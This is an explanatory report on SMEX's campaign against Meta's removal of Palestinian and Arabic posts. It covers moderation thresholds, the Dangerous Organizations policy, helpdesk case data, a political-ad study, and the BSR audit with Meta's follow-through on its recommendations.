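# SMEX's campaign against Meta's removal of Palestinian and Arabic content

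## SMEX and the way Meta moderates Arabic posts

SMEX, short for Social Media Exchange, is a non-profit in Beirut that defends free expression and privacy online across West Asia and North Africa. Since May 2021 it has campaigned against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for removing Palestinian and Arabic posts that break none of the company's rules. A founder told MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, that the group started in 2008 by training journalists and civil society groups to use technology, and moved to digital rights a few years later as threats to online activists grew.

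SMEX usually dates the opening of its Digital Safety Helpdesk to 2019, though an early SMEX article gives April 2020. The free service helps activists, journalists, rights groups and others with online problems such as hacked phones and suspended accounts. SMEX can escalate cases involving a platform, which means taking them directly to company staff instead of using the ordinary appeal form. SMEX also belongs to the MENA Alliance for Digital Rights, which SMEX's *Annual Activity Report 2024* describes as a network of 20 organisations that coordinate their advocacy in the region. The work against Meta includes both SMEX's own efforts and the alliance's.

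Two outbreaks of violence shaped the campaign. In April and May 2021 Palestinians protested against the planned eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of occupied East Jerusalem. Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque during prayers on 7 May. From 10 May Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, fired rockets into Israel and Israel bombed Gaza, until the two agreed to a ceasefire on 20 May. On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led attackers killed an estimated 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 200 hostages. Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed around 18,700 people by 14 December, according to Gazan authorities cited in Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), and the toll kept rising.

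### One post's path through the system

In a hypothetical example, a woman in Nablus writes on Facebook, in Palestinian Arabic, that her cousin died in an air strike last night, and she calls him a *shaheed*. English speakers usually translate the word as "martyr", but it has several meanings, and many people use it without expressing approval of violence. The cousin belonged to no armed group, and the post breaks none of Meta's rules.

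Meta first scores a post with a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely the post is to break a given rule, such as the ban on hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a second system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Meta reports in *How technology detects violations* that, for most types of violation, its software finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before any user flags it.

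The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, including any mistakes the reviewers made in reading a dialect. BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), the consultancy Meta commissioned to review its conduct during May 2021, judged that Meta's Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the training data probably contained the reviewers' errors. If enough reviewers took *shaheed* for praise of a militant, the models give the post from Nablus a high score.

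In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announced a phased move to more advanced moderation models, which it says cover the languages of 98% of people online and cope better with regional code words and slang. The early results it published concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they don't show how well the new models handle a Palestinian's post about a death in the family.

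The platform acts on a post automatically if its score exceeds the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the post scores 85%, the platform removes it without anyone at Meta having read it. Meta raises and lowers this threshold. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised filters that need "much higher confidence" before removing a post, as quoted in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025).

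Once Meta's staff have judged a video or image to break the rules, they can add it to a bank, and software then removes matching copies. If they add one by mistake, the software removes every copy, including any whose caption condemns what the video or image shows.

A human reviewer might have seen the woman's post if it had received a lower score. Reviewers see the potentially most harmful content first, and Meta notes that software may settle even a user's report without them. Spoken Arabic also differs a good deal from country to country, so a Moroccan reviewer may miss what a Palestinian would understand at once. BSR thought it possible that in May 2021 Meta had not sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Hebrew reviewers had no comparable problem, since people speak the language mainly in one country. Meta had too few reviewers in both languages, and on peak days its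 case load rose as much as tenfold.

In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic content to the moderators most likely to know its dialect. Meta says the benefit is greater precision for "high severity content". It expects fewer errors, but the update contains no error rates from before or after the launch.

If the reviewer removes the post by mistake, the user may receive a strike, a mark against her account, and accumulated strikes lead to restrictions. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, as it stood in November 2024, the first strike usually brings only a warning. The second to sixth block particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting or commenting for a day, and from the tenth the ban lasts 30 days. These penalties apply to Facebook accounts, although Meta also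 counts strikes on Instagram. Penalties are harsher for breaking the most serious rules, and a user can lose access to live video and advertising at the first strike.

A penalty may also reduce the reach of a user's later posts. BSR found that Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it placed their posts lower in other people's feeds. The user sees only that fewer people respond, and she cannot tell a penalty from a technical fault. Instagram had such faults in May 2021. Users call this "shadow banning". Several hundred reported it in 2023 to Human Rights Watch, which found the claims hard to verify, partly because Meta sends no notice.

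If an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and deletes the strike. But the software that removed the post may also reject the appeal. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation, and its rulings on individual cases bind the company. Its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision describes how Meta's automated systems removed an Instagram video in November 2023 that showed dead and injured people, including children, near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and Meta's systems automatically rejected the appeal because the classifiers showed high confidence in a violation. Meta reversed its decision only after the Board took up the case. Human Rights Watch collected over 300 cases in which users could not appeal because the appeal button was missing or did not work. People who never appeal keep the strike, so a helpdesk that can contact company staff can matter a great deal to them.

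### How the DOI policy reaches ordinary speech

The woman in Nablus is most likely to have a post removed under Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) policy, which bans support for listed groups and people. The top tier of the list currently includes those that the US government has designated as Foreign Terrorist Organizations or Specially Designated Global Terrorists. Meta removes posts that glorify or support them. It also removes "unclear references", so a writer who mentions them without stating her attitude may lose her post too.

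Some of the designated organisations, including Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, are political movements with armed wings. Hamas also ran Gaza's public services, so a resident who praised the local government for reopening a clinic could be praising a banned organisation. BSR noted that the policy made no exception for praise of such groups in their governing role. The policy could also affect news. Human Rights Watch describes a repost from the Turkish broadcaster TRT's Arabic account, which carried a statement by Gaza's health ministry that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. Instagram removed the repost under the DOI policy, presumably because the ministry answered to Hamas. The policy allows reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but Meta says it removes posts by default when the intention is unclear.

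In May 2021, a worker at one of Meta's contractors added #AlAqsa to a blocklist, drawing on an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to write about the mosque.

*Shaheed* is the clearest case. Meta had treated the word as praise when people applied it to someone on the DOI list, and it accounted for more removals on the company's platforms than any other word or phrase, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024). The Oversight Board considered this approach too broad because it ignored the word's other meanings and could lead Meta to remove posts that only reported on violence. Meta agreed in July 2024 to narrow it.

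BSR and Human Rights Watch disagree about how much US law requires of Meta. BSR accepted that an American company must obey the ban on "material support" for designated terrorist groups, and noted that terrorist designations worldwide fall disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim. Human Rights Watch replies that, as far as is publicly known, US law does not forbid listed groups from using free social media platforms. If that is right, Meta itself chose many of the policy's limits on what ordinary users may say about those groups.

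### What a lower threshold does

A higher threshold leaves up more content that breaks the rules (under-enforcement), while a lower one leads Meta to remove or restrict more content that breaks no rule, or to penalise its author (over-enforcement). The numbers in this table are invented. In this example, a classifier has scored 1,000 comments, of which 120 are harmful and 880 harmless. The scores are roughly accurate, so nine in ten comments scored above 80% are harmful, as are three in ten of those scored between 25% and 40%.

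| Meta hides comments that score at least | Harmful, hidden | Harmless, hidden | Harmful, still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 5 | 75 |
| 40% | 81 | 29 | 39 |
| 25% | 108 | 92 | 12 |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% hides 63 more harmful comments and 87 more harmless ones, which raises the harmless share of hidden comments from a tenth to almost half. The classifier's errors with dialect also matter more at the lower threshold. If it gave another 50 harmless comments a score of 30% when they deserved 10%, they would stay visible at a threshold of 80% but all be hidden at 25%. Meta would then have hidden more harmless comments (142) than harmful ones (108).

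Meta normally hid comments that scored 80% or higher. After 7 October 2023, it lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories alone. Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Newley Purnell, who had seen internal documents, reported the changes that October in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). US senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the figures in a letter to Zuckerberg in December.

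The 25% figure reported by the Journal applied only to a hostile-speech classifier for Instagram comments, and depended on the commenter's location. Meta hid the comments rather than deleting them. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) reports that users described hidden comments as sitting at the bottom of the comments section, where readers had to click to see them. The Intercept saw harmless comments hidden this way, including the three flags and a comment made up only of hashtags such as #Gaza and #ceasefirenow. Meta's spokesman said that the company hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. No evidence links those comments to the 25% setting, since the commenters may have been anywhere.

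Meta said it needed a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories to match its results in other regions, because more comments from there broke its rules. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Journal's article, adds that comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories had risen five- to tenfold, and that the 40% setting had worked elsewhere but not there. Meta's reason is coherent if the aim is to leave roughly the same amount of abuse visible everywhere, but the lower threshold treats individuals unequally. If two comments both scored 30%, Meta would hide the one from Ramallah and show the one from Beirut. Muslim employees objected internally that Meta had promised to apply its policies equally around the world. Meta also acknowledged internally that it was not using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments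 because it lacked data.

In the same weeks, Meta also lowered the threshold for deleting graphic and violent content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. It lowered the threshold for keeping content out of recommendations too, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta removes 795,000 posts after EU rebuke on Hamas content* reported.

A company can have sound reasons to accept more errors in a crisis. Hiding a comment makes sense when the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the damage done by leaving a harmful comment up, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, multiplied by the damage done by hiding a harmless one. A threshold of 80% therefore treats wrongly hiding a comment as four times as bad as missing a harmful one, while a threshold of 25% treats missing a harmful comment as three times as bad as wrongly hiding one. War can plausibly make missed comments the greater danger, because incitement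 may lead to an attack before any reviewer reaches it, and after 7 October the attackers used social media to broadcast their atrocities. Hiding a comment is also mild and easy to reverse. Meta also had to consider regulators, since the European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of annual revenue.

Meta said it lowered the deletion threshold for safety, and it knew that this would make mistaken removals more likely. To soften the effect, it did not issue strikes when software removed a video only because it matched one in a bank. The errors also affected content about Israeli victims. Alongside the Al-Shifa case, the Oversight Board took up a second case about a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers for her life, which a user had posted so that people would understand the horror of the attack.

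But a wrongful removal also does more harm in wartime, when journalists can hardly get in and a neighbour's video may be the only record of a strike. The Oversight Board accepted that a company may temporarily put safety first, but not that this justified removing graphic footage that people share to condemn or raise awareness of possible war crimes. It warned that such removals can deprive people on the ground of information they need for their safety. Meta had described its lower deletion thresholds as temporary, but they were still in force on 11 December 2023, nine weeks after the attack.

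## How SMEX documents removals

SMEX documents Meta's removals through records of the cases users bring to its helpdesk and a study of political ads it released in July 2025. The helpdesk handles cases individually and sometimes gets an account restored. In the ad study, SMEX tried to compare how Meta treats the two sides of the conflict.

### What happens to a report

Someone whose post Facebook has taken down can contact SMEX's helpdesk by email, Signal or WhatsApp. In 2021, four-fifths of reports came by email, partly because SMEX opened its WhatsApp line only that July. A year later, 219 of almost 300 reports came through WhatsApp.

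SMEX staff log each message in Zammad, an open-source program for tracking support requests, and note the platform. A coordinator then investigates and files the case as either a technical issue or a social violation. Social violations include harassment, blackmail and hate speech. Technical issues cover hacked accounts, requests for password advice and accounts that a platform has suspended, so wrongful suspensions are filed in the same category as hacking. Anyone in immediate physical danger, for instance after a death threat or an arrest, is helped first.

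The coordinator also decides whether to escalate a case to the company. Under the rules SMEX described in 2021, the user must be a journalist, blogger, activist or human rights defender, or belong to a civil society group, an alternative media outlet or a political collective. SMEX makes an exception for what it calls "Real World Harm", which the woman in Nablus would need because she fits none of these categories. By 2022 SMEX was also referring every case of sexual extortion or online harassment, whoever the victim was. Its staff helped users file their own appeals and asked platforms to have a person review automated decisions.

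The company may then restore the post or account, refuse, or never answer. SMEX removes names from its records and looks for patterns, such as suspensions over the word *shaheed*. It reports these patterns to the company and proposes rule changes. In May 2021, SMEX and other digital-rights groups held talks with the platforms, and SMEX brought its records of suspended accounts.

### The numbers since 2021

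SMEX's published totals cover every platform and every kind of problem. The figure for 2023 comes from IFEX, a network of free-expression groups.

| Year | Cases | On Facebook | On Instagram | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 112 | 57 (51%) | 27 (24%) | about 50 |
| 2022 | almost 300 | 52% | 31% | – |
| 2023 | about 650 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,517 | 313 (21%) | 838 (55%) | 578 |

The total rose more than thirteenfold in three years. Over the same period SMEX trained more staff, added WhatsApp and became better known, and a war began, so the increase doesn't show that Meta made thirteen times as many mistakes.

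SMEX's review of 2022 attributes 20.3% of cases to "unjustified suspensions", but later describes the same 20.3% simply as account suspensions. SMEX seems to have counted as unjustified every suspension that a user reported.

SMEX's fullest figures are for 2024, when suspended accounts made up 30% of the problems, disputes over content moderation another 30%, and blocks on activities such as posting 24%. SMEX closed 1,314 of the 1,517 cases. It fully resolved 565 (37% of all cases, or 43% of the closed ones) and closed the other 749 without fully solving the problem. SMEX doesn't define "fully resolved". The term presumably covers both recovering a hacked account and persuading Meta to restore a post, but only a restored post is evidence about Meta's moderation. SMEX also doesn't say how many of the 578 escalations succeeded.

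The war in Gaza accounted for 708 of the cases and the war in Lebanon for 53. SMEX says it resolved about 51% of these, or roughly 390. If it meant the same thing by "resolved" both times, it resolved only about 175 of the other 756 cases, or 23%. The difference may be because activists and journalists, whose cases SMEX can escalate, brought two-thirds of the war cases but only about half of all cases. In June 2024, SMEX handled 132 cases, 51 of them from Gaza, and attributed the Gaza cases largely to unfair moderation by Meta.

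Only a partial count is available for 2025. According to SMEX (2025), by mid-August the helpdesk had received 279 cases from human rights defenders after platforms took down their content, 180 from journalists, who were mainly publishing about Gaza, and 214 involving online gender-based violence. These groups may overlap, so they can't safely be added together. In December 2025, SMEX's home page listed 3,381 tickets and 1,289 escalations since the helpdesk opened. Subtracting the totals for 2021 to 2024 leaves about 800 tickets for the helpdesk's first months and 2025 combined. Unless the counter was out of date, the helpdesk received considerably fewer tickets in 2025 than in 2024.

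SMEX reported slower replies from platforms and fewer satisfactory outcomes. A reply could take 14 days, and a small share of cases never got one. For a journalist locked out of her account during a war, a two-week wait removes most of the value of getting it back. SMEX had particular trouble with Meta over impersonation. The company sent victims a form to fill in, and its staff ended the exchange with a standard message that the risk of imminent harm was "not clear". SMEX links the decline to layoffs among moderators and safety staff. It gives no average reply times for earlier years, so the size of the slowdown is unknown, but its technology lead had already ranked Meta behind Twitter and Google for responsiveness in 2022. In 2026 SMEX again wrote that platforms' response times had worsened.

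### What users' reports can prove

When Meta restores an account after SMEX complains, it has usually accepted that the penalty was wrong. Hundreds of cases were resolved in a year, most of them presumably on Meta's platforms, so it seems that such errors happen regularly and that an outside group can get some of them reversed.

SMEX's case counts can't show how common Meta's errors are. SMEX hears only from people who notice a removal, know that the helpdesk exists and think it worth contacting. Nobody outside Meta knows how many others lost a post and didn't report it. Unresolved cases are just as hard to interpret, since Meta may have been right to remove the content or may never have reviewed the complaint.

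The counts also cannot show whether one side suffers more wrongful removals. If Meta wrongly removed 1,000 posts by supporters of the Palestinians and 1,000 by supporters of Israel, and one in ten of the Palestinians' supporters complained to SMEX but only one in a thousand of Israel's did, the helpdesk would record 100 cases from the first group and 1 from the second, even though Meta had treated them alike. These reporting rates are hypothetical, but an Israeli whose post disappears has little reason to write to an organisation in Beirut.

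Human Rights Watch had the same difficulty with a larger collection. In October 2023 it asked in English, Arabic and Hebrew for evidence of online censorship of any viewpoint, and by 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers checked the screenshots and context of each, and dropped those that lacked evidence or might amount to incitement. Of the 1,050 that remained, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. However, the group made its request through its own social media accounts, and people who follow a human rights organisation that often criticises Israel aren't representative of Facebook users. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. Most of the posts were also in English, so the collection is weak evidence of how Meta handles Arabic.

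The collection has one advantage over SMEX's totals because someone outside Meta examined every post and judged it harmless. It is therefore better evidence of over-enforcement in individual cases, though it can't be used to calculate how often over-enforcement happens.

7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, runs an online form for reporting removals. In *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (2026), Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University analysed 3,520 of the cases submitted about Facebook and Instagram. Cristiano had much less evidence than Human Rights Watch. Only 18% of the cases included a screenshot of the content at issue, and 31% had no screenshot at all, so for most cases the researchers had no image from which to judge whether Meta had made a mistake.

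They could follow what happened next because 7amleh is a Trusted Partner, an outside organisation with a special channel for reporting problems to Meta. 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals. Meta left nearly half (1,355) unanswered and upheld its decision in 664. The number of reversals is less certain. Cristiano gives 926 restored cases in one place, but separate counts for the periods before and after 7 October 2023 add up to only 347. The two figures probably refer to different sets of cases.

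Some of the study's conclusions go further than its data. Cristiano acknowledges that the cases show how often users report wrongful moderation, but can't show whether Palestinian content is more likely than other content to be wrongly moderated. Yet he calls the pattern an "intentional erasure" of Palestinians' digital presence, though complaints alone can't establish Meta's intent.

In response to appeals, Meta admitted to 14 wrongful content removals in cases from before 7 October and 248 in cases from afterwards. Cristiano takes this as a sign that moderation became less accurate. He may well be right, given the lower thresholds, but the number could also have risen because Meta became more willing to review cases and admit mistakes.

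Users submitted 1,938 cases in the 33 months before 7 October 2023 and 1,582 in the 26 months after it, or about 60 a month in both periods. SMEX's caseload grew fivefold between 2022 and 2024. The two groups were collecting complaints about the same company during the same war, so the capacity and visibility of the collector must matter a great deal. Adding the collections together could count the same removal more than once, since a user may report it to several organisations.

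Kishtwari (2026) covered the 7amleh study for the British outlet Novara Media in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*. She asked Meta for comment, but the article contains no reply.

### The study of political ads

SMEX began its ad study, *When Transparency Fails*, after many complaints in 2023 and 2024 that Meta had taken down pro-Palestinian ads without good reason. This time SMEX took more than 4,500 ads from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive, instead of relying on complainants. This method improves on counting complaints because an ad could enter the sample whether or not anyone had objected to its removal.

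Meta requires advertisers who run ads about social issues, elections or politics to prove their identity and attach a "Paid for by" disclaimer. SMEX selected English-language ads that ran in the United States with an estimated audience above one million, and analysed them using about thirty keywords, including "Gaza", "hostages", "genocide" and "Stand with Israel".

SMEX first looked at 16 to 21 October 2023, when Meta's moderators were under extreme pressure, and 5 to 10 August 2024, which it chose to see whether any unequal treatment had outlasted the emergency. It later added a third period, 7 to 21 May 2024, when the Oversight Board was inviting public comments on the slogan "from the river to the sea".

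Staff then sorted the ads by which side they supported. They generally counted calls for a ceasefire as pro-Palestinian and calls for continued military action as pro-Israeli. They classed appeals for aid by who would receive it, and left out appeals for both peoples. They also recorded whether Meta had removed each ad, whether it had a disclaimer, and whether it contained misinformation, hate speech or incitement.

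Most of the ads Meta removed lacked a proper disclaimer. But SMEX also found that when ads broke a rule, Meta removed the pro-Palestinian ones sooner, often on the day they appeared, while pro-Israeli ads stayed up longer and got more views. SMEX charts the average time before removal for each side, but its text doesn't give the gap in days or the number of removed ads behind the averages. If there were only a few dozen, two or three slow removals could shift an average considerably.

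How SMEX measured the delay is also unclear. It complains that the data Meta lets researchers download include an ad's start and stop times, but not whether Meta removed the ad, why, or how long it had been running by then. SMEX may have treated the stop time as the time of removal, but an ad can also stop because its buyer's campaign has ended.

The missing reasons are a bigger problem, because without them SMEX couldn't properly test its claim that the gap in timing existed regardless of the reason for removal. The library does identify ads without a disclaimer. Media Matters, a US media watchdog, quotes the notice on one ad about Gaza, which "didn't include a verified 'Paid for by' disclaimer, so it was removed." For other removals, Meta often cites only its advertising standards in general. Software can spot a missing disclaimer far more easily than hate speech in a video, so if one side's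 violations were mostly missing disclaimers, a neutral system would remove its ads faster. SMEX observed that misinformation in pro-Israeli ads often came in videos, which more easily escape detection.

How SMEX sorted the ads by side may add to the difficulty. It counted most ceasefire appeals as pro-Palestinian, so the pro-Palestinian ads came largely from humanitarian organisations such as Doctors Without Borders, while media companies and advocacy groups placed most of the pro-Israeli ads. Any difference in how Meta treats charities and media companies would look like a difference in how it treats the two sides. A ceasefire appeal also isn't necessarily pro-Palestinian, since a person can want a ceasefire to bring the hostages home.

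SMEX found identical ads that Meta had removed from one page and left up on another, but this may not be evidence of bias. Under the rules on political ads, the same ad can be allowed on a page that has completed the identity check and forbidden on one that hasn't. Chance may also play a part. SMEX cites research by Paul Bouchaud on 16 EU countries, in which Meta's checks for political ads had a false-negative rate of 95.2%. With so many ads missed, Meta would often remove one ad and leave up an identical one even without bias.

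The findings on misinformation depend heavily on SMEX's own definition, which includes opinions stated as facts and the omission of key information. By this standard, an ad is misinformation if it equates Hamas with ISIS or calls "from the river to the sea" inherently antisemitic. Many people would call those contestable opinions, and pro-Israeli advertisers are much more likely to express them. SMEX had also argued to the Oversight Board that the slogan isn't inherently hate speech, so it was judging a dispute in which it had taken a side. It doesn't mention having a second person code the same ads independently. Meta's own rule is much narrower, and removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. SMEX accepts that Meta had no duty to remove everything SMEX coded as false.

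SMEX marked an ad as misinformation if it blamed either Israel or Hamas with certainty for the explosion at Gaza's al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023, because when the ads ran, investigators had not established who was responsible. It then says that investigations have since confirmed Israel's responsibility, but cites none. Its only source on the explosion is a Human Rights Watch analysis from November 2023, which found that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket and called for a full investigation. This weakens confidence in SMEX's judgement of what counts as an established fact, though it doesn't affect the timing of removals.

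The study also included no Arabic ads. SMEX wanted to test Meta where its rules and moderation are most developed, so that Meta could not blame unequal results on poor language skills. That is a sensible reason, but it means the study can't support SMEX's complaints about Arabic moderation.

Meta also removed several ads from the pro-Israeli Jewish News Syndicate, as well as from Democracy Now, which SMEX classes as pro-Palestinian, and cited similarly vague grounds for both. In 2026 SMEX nevertheless said the study showed that Meta "has consistently favored Israeli propaganda ads". That claim is too strong, because the reasons for the removals are unknown and the gap in timing has several possible causes.

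SMEX's criticism of Meta's ad library is better supported. Some ads in the downloaded data did not appear when researchers searched the library for the ads' exact words, even while the ads were still running. In August 2024 Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to track how public posts spread. SMEX asked Meta to publish the specific reason and time for each removal, and to let researchers search for ads by ID number. Meta appeared to have added the ID search by May 2025.

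## The 2021 demands, the BSR audit and what Meta carried out

In May 2021, the month of its talks with the platforms, SMEX joined 7amleh, the Samir Kassir Foundation and four other groups in publishing a petition, *#SavePalestinianVoices*, addressed to Facebook (as Meta was then called) and Twitter. It drew 6,847 signatures.

### The demands of May 2021

SMEX's most far-reaching demand was that both companies stop automated moderation of Palestinian content until human moderators had reviewed it. Under that rule, the post from Nablus, which scored 85%, would have stayed up until someone read it. But Facebook had too few Arabic reviewers for the surge in cases that month, so real incitement would also have stayed up while it awaited review. Human reviewers could also make mistakes. That May, two of them judged that a harmless repost of an Al Jazeera news story broke the DOI policy, and Facebook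 could not later explain why, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

SMEX also wanted the companies to investigate the removals, restore whatever they had wrongly taken down and name the exact rule each post had broken. It asked for detailed data on requests from Israel's Cyber Unit, a government office that asks platforms to remove content.

Facebook blamed technical errors, and Instagram described a "global technical" glitch unrelated to any particular topic (Sethi, 2021). SMEX rejected this explanation because Facebook had reported two such errors within 48 hours and both had affected Palestinians at a critical moment. BSR's later review supports part of Facebook's explanation. A worldwide fault on 5 and 6 May stopped people from posting Instagram stories that contained re-shared posts, and people trying to publicise an eviction would have noticed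 it more than most. But a fault in stories doesn't explain why Facebook removed ordinary posts under the DOI policy, and #AlAqsa had been hidden because of a contractor's mistake.

SMEX then joined a larger coalition, #StopSilencingPalestine. The Samir Kassir Foundation's *Tell Facebook* (2021) credits the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, with launching it. Access Now's *Global Civil Society Coalition Calls On Facebook To #StopSilencingPalestine* counts 17 organisations and more than 50 artists, journalists and human rights defenders behind the campaign. EFF's *Tell Facebook* gives the five demands in full:

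- a full, independent and public audit of how Facebook moderates content about Palestine
- complete figures on the Israeli government's requests, both legal and voluntary, and on how often Facebook complied
- disclosure of where Facebook used automation on this content, with the classifiers and their error rates
- publication of the rules on terrorism and extremism, including the lists of banned groups
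- a commitment to design policies on Palestinian content together with civil society

The coalition asked Facebook to disclose how its automated moderation worked, but did not repeat SMEX's call to halt it. A company could make that disclosure without first hiring thousands of reviewers.

### How the audit came about

The coalition got a version of its first demand. On 14 September 2021 the Oversight Board (2021) ruled on a case in which a user in Egypt had shared an Al Jazeera report about a threat from Hamas's military wing. Facebook had removed the post and restored it only after the Board selected the case. The Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR the same month.

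SMEX credits civil society's campaigns with bringing the review about. Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, says the review followed the Board's recommendation (Sissons, in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*). In its formal response to BSR, Meta adds that planning began before the Board ruled, but gives no date (Meta, 2022). If planning started in the summer of 2021, the coalition's demand may well have helped, though no published document shows that it did.

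BSR's review was narrower than the audit the coalition had asked for. It covered only May 2021, and Meta chose a "rapid" review over a full human rights impact assessment so that work could start quickly. BSR wrote that its findings should not be considered an audit because they depended on the accuracy of what Meta and others had told it.

### What BSR found

BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its report in September 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, and it examined internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases, decisions by software and reviewers, and individual removals and account restrictions. It published no error rates because it judged the data not good enough for formal disclosure. It also could not tell how much moderation would have been correct, because nobody had measured how much content from Israel or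 Palestine broke the rules.

Within those limits, BSR found both kinds of error in both languages.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Over-enforcement | Greater than in Hebrew, per user | Some Israeli users wrongly lost posts or had their accounts restricted |
| Under-enforcement | Incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas stayed up, some of it from Palestinian political authorities | Greater than in Arabic, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had just lost Hebrew-speaking staff |

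Meta's systems also flagged possible violations before any user reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this largely to the terrorism rules and to the Arabic hostile-speech classifier, which had no Hebrew counterpart.

The per-user comparison adjusts for the sizes of the two language groups, but not for any difference in how often they break the rules. Suppose Meta removed 10,000 Arabic posts and 2,000 Hebrew ones from groups of equal size, and one removal in ten was wrong in each language. Arabic speakers would face 1,000 wrongful removals and Hebrew speakers 200, even though the moderators were equally accurate in both languages. BSR acknowledged this limitation. Its case that moderation was less accurate in Arabic is based on the problems with dialect.

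False strikes had lasting effects because they could reduce the reach of later posts. But some of the lost reach had other causes. Meta had temporarily reduced the visibility of all repeatedly re-shared content in Israel and Palestine, whatever its subject, to lower the risk of violence. It had also applied stricter rules on threats and calls to bring weapons, in Jerusalem from 23 April and in all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza from 13 May.

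BSR blamed the #AlAqsa block on a lack of oversight at Meta. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published the reason the next day. Sissons later wrote that the block "never should have happened".

BSR concluded that Meta's conduct appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. In an article on the report, SMEX wrote that BSR had confirmed that Meta's policies "violated Palestinian human rights". This is stronger than BSR's wording, since BSR specified that an adverse impact does not imply a legal breach. The joint statement that SMEX issued with 71 other organisations mentions under-enforcement in Hebrew but not in Arabic.

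### The dispute over intent

BSR called bias intentional if Meta deliberately treated some people differently, and unintentional if a policy that looked neutral affected some people more than others. It found several instances of unintentional bias, including Meta's lack of an exception for praise of Hamas as a government. It found no evidence that Meta or its employees meant to harm or favour any group.

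In the joint statement, SMEX and its co-signatories praised BSR's work but rejected its conclusion that the bias was unintentional. They had warned Meta for years that its moderation disproportionately affected Palestinians. They argued that even if the bias had begun by accident, "the unintentional became intentional" because Meta knew about it and failed to act.

The argument is strong as a claim about responsibility. BSR's framework supports the signatories here because it counts a company's omissions among its actions, and under the UN principles, a company should address harm whether or not it meant to cause any. The argument is weaker as a claim about motive. Meta may have left the dialect problem alone because fixing it was expensive, without wanting Palestinians in particular to lose their posts. Showing that it wanted this would require evidence such as internal messages in which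 managers refused to fix the problem because of who would benefit.

BSR found no such messages, but interviews with Meta's staff and files supplied by Meta are not a strong test for hostility that people would want to hide. By September 2022, Meta had launched a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier and changed how contractors add words to blocklists. The signatories' case gets stronger for the years after the report, because a consultancy Meta had hired had by then described the defects in writing.

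### The 21 recommendations

In September 2022 Meta promised to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and 4 in part, and to assess whether another 6 were feasible. It declined one, which was to fund public research into what counter-terrorism law should require of social media. Its later updates, which include Meta (2023), Meta (2024) and a final one in December 2025, cover progress up to 30 June of each year.

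| Meta's update | Implemented | In progress | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta finished only two of the six recommendations added to the total in the final year. The other four had been listed as "closed", a category Meta previously used for steps it had completed by September 2022, before BSR's report came out. Two of the four are the new checks on blocklists, and the others are Meta's reviews of how accurately it applies the DOI policy in Arabic and its monitoring of errors during a crisis. If Meta still counted these four separately, the total would be 12. BSR's work may still have contributed to the blocklist checks, as Sissons wrote that the exercise had already led to significant changes.

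Meta also describes all 16 recommendations as "fully implemented", but it counts a recommendation as complete when it has carried out its commitment in full or in part. For example, BSR had asked Meta to consult outsiders and publish its understanding of its obligations under US terrorism law, which BSR and Human Rights Watch disagree about. Meta agreed to do this in part and marked it complete in 2023, citing its consultations and briefings but no published explanation. In the same update, it marked the work on Hebrew classifiers complete, but in October 2023 it still wasn't using the hostile-speech classifier on Hebrew Instagram comments.

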